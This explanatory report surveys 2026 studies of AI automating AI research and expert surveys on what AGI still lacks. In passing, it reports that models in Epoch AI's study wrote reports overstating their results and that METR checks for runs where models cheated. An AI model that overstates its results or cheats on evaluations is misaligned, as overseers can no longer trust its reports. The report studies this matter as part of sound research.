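*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would go from matching the best expert attempts to being 2.3 times as efficient in about three and a half months.

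Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October, tested whether AI models can invent new training methods. Researchers had recently found a better training method, and Epoch asked two models that had never seen it to invent one as good. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores don't measure invention.

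In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers to research from start to finish, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues chose these judges because they consider anonymous peer review overstretched and partly a matter of luck. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post that also draws on two case studies, argues that the usual benchmarks cover only narrow work with easily checked results.

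| Study | What the AI had to supply | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Experiments and conclusions | Best of the experts' attempts | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Epoch AI | A new training method | Gain from a known human invention | 15% and 2% of the gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A complete answer to an open question | The original authors' judgement | Both rejected |

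All three results can be true, because choosing the next experiment well is different from having the idea that makes the experiment worthwhile. Suppose a team wants to train a small language model faster. A good experimenter will quickly find the best settings for the existing method. But no amount of tuning would have led to Muon, a new way of turning error signals into changes to the weights, which cut training time by 21% in a public contest of this kind in October 2024.

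The comparisons also differ in how demanding they are. Epoch measured its models against one successful invention, picked because it had worked. Most researchers given the same budget would presumably have failed as well. If a human team had a one in 50 chance of finding such a method, two teams would both fail 96% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also had no group of people attempt the same questions in six days. Their result shows that the work wasn't good enough for the people who knew the subject best, but not how an outside researcher would have done. Two projects are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

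The models also differed, since Opus 5.5 came out after the models Epoch used and after Kirgis and colleagues' study. With efficiency doubling every three months, a three-month gap matters, though models may get better at choosing experiments without getting correspondingly better at inventing.

The overstated reports are harder to excuse than the failure to find a new method, which can be bad luck. Describing a small gain as a large one is a mistake of judgement, like Astra's treatment of its own token limit as a discovery. An organisation running thousands of such projects would have to check every conclusion, or it would build on results that weren't real.

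The proofs described earlier show that AI systems can sometimes produce original ideas. Progress in AI research may be less even, though, because some ideas take much longer to test. A model can check a step in a proof within seconds, but a new method for continual learning might look fine for a week and fail after six months. If much of past progress came from a few ideas whose value became clear only at scale, as the studies of training efficiency suggest, some of the most valuable ideas will also be the slowest and most expensive to check.

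### How much of the work people still do

AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each one to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model helped more. The pilot can't show what either model would have done without a person, or what the people would have done without AI.

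METR also examined AI's effect on a whole company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. It adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

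AI could double the speed of a project while people remained essential to it. If AI did half of the work almost instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the project would take about half as long. If AI did 90% of the work that way, the project would go about ten times as fast, but it would still stop if the people left. The remaining tenth might be the choice of what to study. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

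Failures are just as hard to interpret. An agent may run out of tokens, lose its notes or lack access to a program it needs, and an observer sees only a poor result. To guard against this, METR chooses a suitable harness for each model on a separate set of tasks, fixes false failures and checks that the model had enough tokens. It also looks for runs where the model cheated, since these would otherwise count as successes. A project judged once, by its final report, gets much less of this scrutiny. On ARC-AGI-3, the right harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from middling to nearly perfect, so six days of failed research with one harness is weak evidence about what the same model could do with another.

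Researchers could separate these explanations by running one model on the same project several times, changing the harness each time and having people contribute only at chosen points. If the work became good once a person picked the question, the missing ability would be choosing questions. If it became good once the agent had better records of its earlier attempts, the problem would be memory, not the client's brief or the idea behind the project.

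## What experts judge to be missing

People who build and study AI systems see many failures that do not appear in published benchmarks, so their judgements of what is missing are useful. Several surveys and interview studies have collected these judgements since 2025, though nearly all predate the results of late 2026.

### Whether scaling up is enough

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, ran the most widely quoted survey (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 people who took part, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

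Respondents answered only the topics they chose. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% probably describes fewer than 475 people. The wording is also broad. Researchers would answer "unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one small new idea or thought the whole field had taken a wrong turn, and even if they expected the new idea to arrive within a year.

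The 24 researchers on AAAI's panel thought current systems were weak at long-term planning and causal reasoning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory for past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Stuart Russell, a contributor to the panel's report, told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling was misplaced without a comparable effort to understand the systems, as TechSpot reports.

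Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the panel, gives her reasons in an article on IBM's website (Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*). Some models could solve olympiad problems but failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She expects AGI to need neural networks combined with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. For example, a symbolic component could check whether a language model's answer makes sense. Many respondents to AAAI's questions on reasoning agreed, with 61.8% estimating that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

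The proofs of 2026 fit Rossi's description in one respect, since Lean, a symbolic program, checked many of them. But Lean only accepts or rejects steps, and a language model had to find those steps, so whether the system is half symbolic depends on the definition used.

### The UK AISI interviews

UK AISI published its list of eight limitations in *Understanding AI Trajectories* in October 2025. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues drew it up from a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and a workshop with its own researchers. They mainly interviewed people who expect the scaling of language models to be enough for AGI, because they wanted to know about barriers in the relatively near future. UK AISI warns that the results don't represent the full range of expert opinion. The results are still useful because even people who were optimistic about scaling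 thought that further advances were needed on every limitation.

UK AISI's summary has six headings. The table sets the evidence it proposed looking for beside some of what has happened since.

| Limitation | Proposed evidence of progress | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes | METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful |
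| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software | Models finish some week-long tasks, mostly in software |
| Complex environments | Better results in field trials such as Project Vend | The shop mostly stopped losing money in its second trial |
| Reliability | Better scores on long reasoning problems and tests of hallucination | The lowest hallucination rates have fallen, but models still overstate their results |
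| Adaptability | Better use of context, and models that adapt their own weights outside the laboratory | Use of long contexts has improved, but deployed weights normally stay frozen |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that prove correct, and papers in leading journals | Models have solved famous problems in mathematics, but the original authors rejected both AI-run projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study |

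Most of the experts agreed that AI agents' lack of original insight was a major shortcoming. They had seen agents write papers that recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones, but their judgement was out of date in mathematics within a year.

An AI system could produce some of the proposed evidence without having the ability it is supposed to show. For example, a journal might accept an AI-written paper because its reviewers were in a hurry. A hypothesis that survives an experiment is better evidence, though it may still be obvious or unimportant.

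### Which limitations experts expected to last

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting panel, ran a survey about particular barriers between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The 277 experts who responded included 63 computer scientists and 57 people working in industry, and the rest were economists and research staff at think tanks. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked them to forecast what share of the panel's experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that each of seven problems was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems.

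| Problem | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | 50% | 30–75% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Metacognition here means knowing what one knows and guiding one's own learning. Experts discussed it together with continual learning, and many considered it the core unsolved problem. One wrote that they didn't know how to solve it with reinforcement learning and that "serious fundamental advances are needed".

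Long-term memory came last because most experts thought known methods, such as databases that a model can search, were improving quickly. Less optimistic experts replied that nobody knew how to make an AI system work continuously for years as a human expert does. The experts were therefore much more confident that AI systems could keep a record of experience than that they could improve from it.

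These percentages forecast what share of the panel would call a barrier serious, not how likely the barrier is to remain. If every expert were certain that exactly 55% of the panel would call metacognition a serious limitation, the median forecast would be 55%, but the chance of a majority would be 100%. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the panel's organisers made this mistake with a similar question about scenarios for AI progress, and corrected their report after readers pointed it out.

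LEAP also asked experts what share of US electricity AI would use, and the median forecast was 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Some experts with low forecasts cited shortages of cooling water and transmission lines. Others expected more efficient chips or a collapse in investment, neither of which would make energy a barrier.

One of the survey's forecasts already looks far too cautious. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Some experts gave low forecasts because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But many doubters had argued that language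 models couldn't do this kind of mathematics at all, and that it would take new architectures or deep conceptual breakthroughs.

### When experts expect AGI

The panel returned to AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
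- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The question was whether and when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all these views would put the overall chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s.

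Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median date was 2047. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They have been accurate over several years, but on geopolitical questions.

The definition partly explains the long wait. A system that did the work of accountants, programmers and lawyers but was mediocre at one other desk job would not qualify. A footnote to the same article sets a different standard, which is to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

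The panel also underestimated short-term progress on one checkable measure. The median expert forecast that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts can't have a track record on AGI itself. It also describes a tendency, seen in limited data, to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away no matter when the question is asked. The median of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for a similar milestone, also 24 years away, but a 2022 survey gave 2060, which was 38 years away.

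Individual forecasters have changed direction too. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*.

### Scaling, integration or a breakthrough

According to *AGI Systems*, OpenAI and Anthropic believe that AGI will emerge from continued scaling of transformers. Results on ARC-AGI-1 are evidence against the strictest version of this view, in which only size and data increase, because larger models failed to solve the benchmark until developers trained them to reason. A broader version, in which companies keep improving their training methods as they scale, has held up much better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

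At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a claim about how people will look back on the period, and that OpenAI didn't say Astra had passed a test for AGI. Nobody can test such a claim yet. Anthropic made a more testable claim in March 2025, when it told the US government it expected AI to match Nobel prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. The new theorems fit that forecast for mathematics, but Epoch AI's staff would not have accepted the best models' work on ordinary research tasks without revision.

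*AGI Systems* argues that the missing work is mostly integration. It compares a single all-purpose model to a chief executive who also does the accounting, engineering and legal work, and predicts that AGI will look more like a company with departments. The large effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3 supports the idea that the system around a model matters. But that harness did not supply a team of specialists, and dedicated memory systems had no reliable advantage on Continual Learning Bench. So far the experiments give more support to building a good harness around one strong model than to dividing the work among specialists.

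Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects scaling to be at least a key part of AGI but thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. Khoja and Hiscott reached a similar conclusion about continual learning. This middle position is hard to refute, because a breakthrough would confirm it, while the lack of one might just mean it hasn't happened yet. Companies also keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 took a new idea or more of the old ones.

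### The case that basic problems remain

The most sceptical critics deny that language models have made fundamental progress. Their list of unsolved problems includes planning tasks with subtasks, learning from video, generalising to new situations, reliability, continual learning and learning from little data. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, had to imitate 971,000 human games of StarCraft II before it could improve by playing against itself. If each game lasted ten minutes, that would be over 18 years of continuous play.

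Two items on this list now look doubtful as barriers. AI systems learned the private games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, which is hard to explain without some ability to generalise. They also complete software projects that take a person a week, which normally requires breaking a task into parts. The critics have a stronger case on data and continual learning. They are partly right about reliability. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, named it as the most likely reason language models might disappoint economically. He worried that people would still have to check every answer, and Epoch AI's staff found that they did have to.

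Yann LeCun agrees that language models lack something basic, and thinks AI needs models of the physical world learned largely from video and other sensory data. The near-chance scores on IntPhys 2 supported his view in 2025, but his argument about accumulating errors has held up less well.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to a separate training phase. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from October 2026, he says that all learning is continual and that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it from its own experience. They consider training on artificial data "a big mistake".

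Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments with that method didn't test for forgetting. Sutton and Javed's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a mind with a trillion adjustable weights that runs on 20 watts. Fetching a trillion 8-bit weights once would take about 40 joules, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of the energy needed to read memory. A 20-watt system uses that much energy in two seconds, so it would have to use only a small fraction of its weights at a time, or run on very different hardware.

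### Sceptics after GPT-6 Astra

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, once said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark as criticism of the industry's focus on language models. He later said, after GPT-6 Astra's result, that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The two statements don't strictly conflict, because another line of research might have progressed even faster, though nobody can check.

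Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of pure scaling, also changed his assessment but kept his theory. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a genuine advance and sees its compact notes about the games as vindication, because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But it is far from clear that he predicted this. Nobody has shown that OpenAI built a symbolic component into Astra, and a language model that learned to write useful symbols by itself would support his opponents at least as much. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the system works. He expects it to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended work. Epoch AI's tests in the following months were consistent with that.

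### How much weight the opinions deserve

Commercial interest affects both sides. Altman, Brockman and Amodei raise money on the expectation that their methods will work. Sutton and LeCun each have a company that depends on those methods falling short, and LeCun left Meta to develop the alternative he favours. Rossi's employer is researching the kind of hybrid system she recommends. University researchers have less money at stake, but they can't see unreleased models or train the largest ones. Someone who has spent a career on symbolic AI also has reasons to hope it will be needed.

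The surveys also go out of date quickly. AAAI published its results in March 2025, months after the first reasoning models, and LEAP's latest answers on AGI came four months before GPT-6 Astra. AAAI's question might get a different result now, partly because "current AI approaches" would refer to different systems.

Agreement between people with opposing interests is more informative than any single percentage. AAAI's academics, LEAP's forecasters, Sutton and some of UK AISI's scaling optimists all list continual learning as a missing ability. However, they may have influenced one another, and they may agree that the ability is missing without agreeing that it is hard to build. Amodei and Sutton both expect a solution, but Amodei expects it to come from ideas close to existing ones, while Sutton thinks the field has to start from a different idea of learning.
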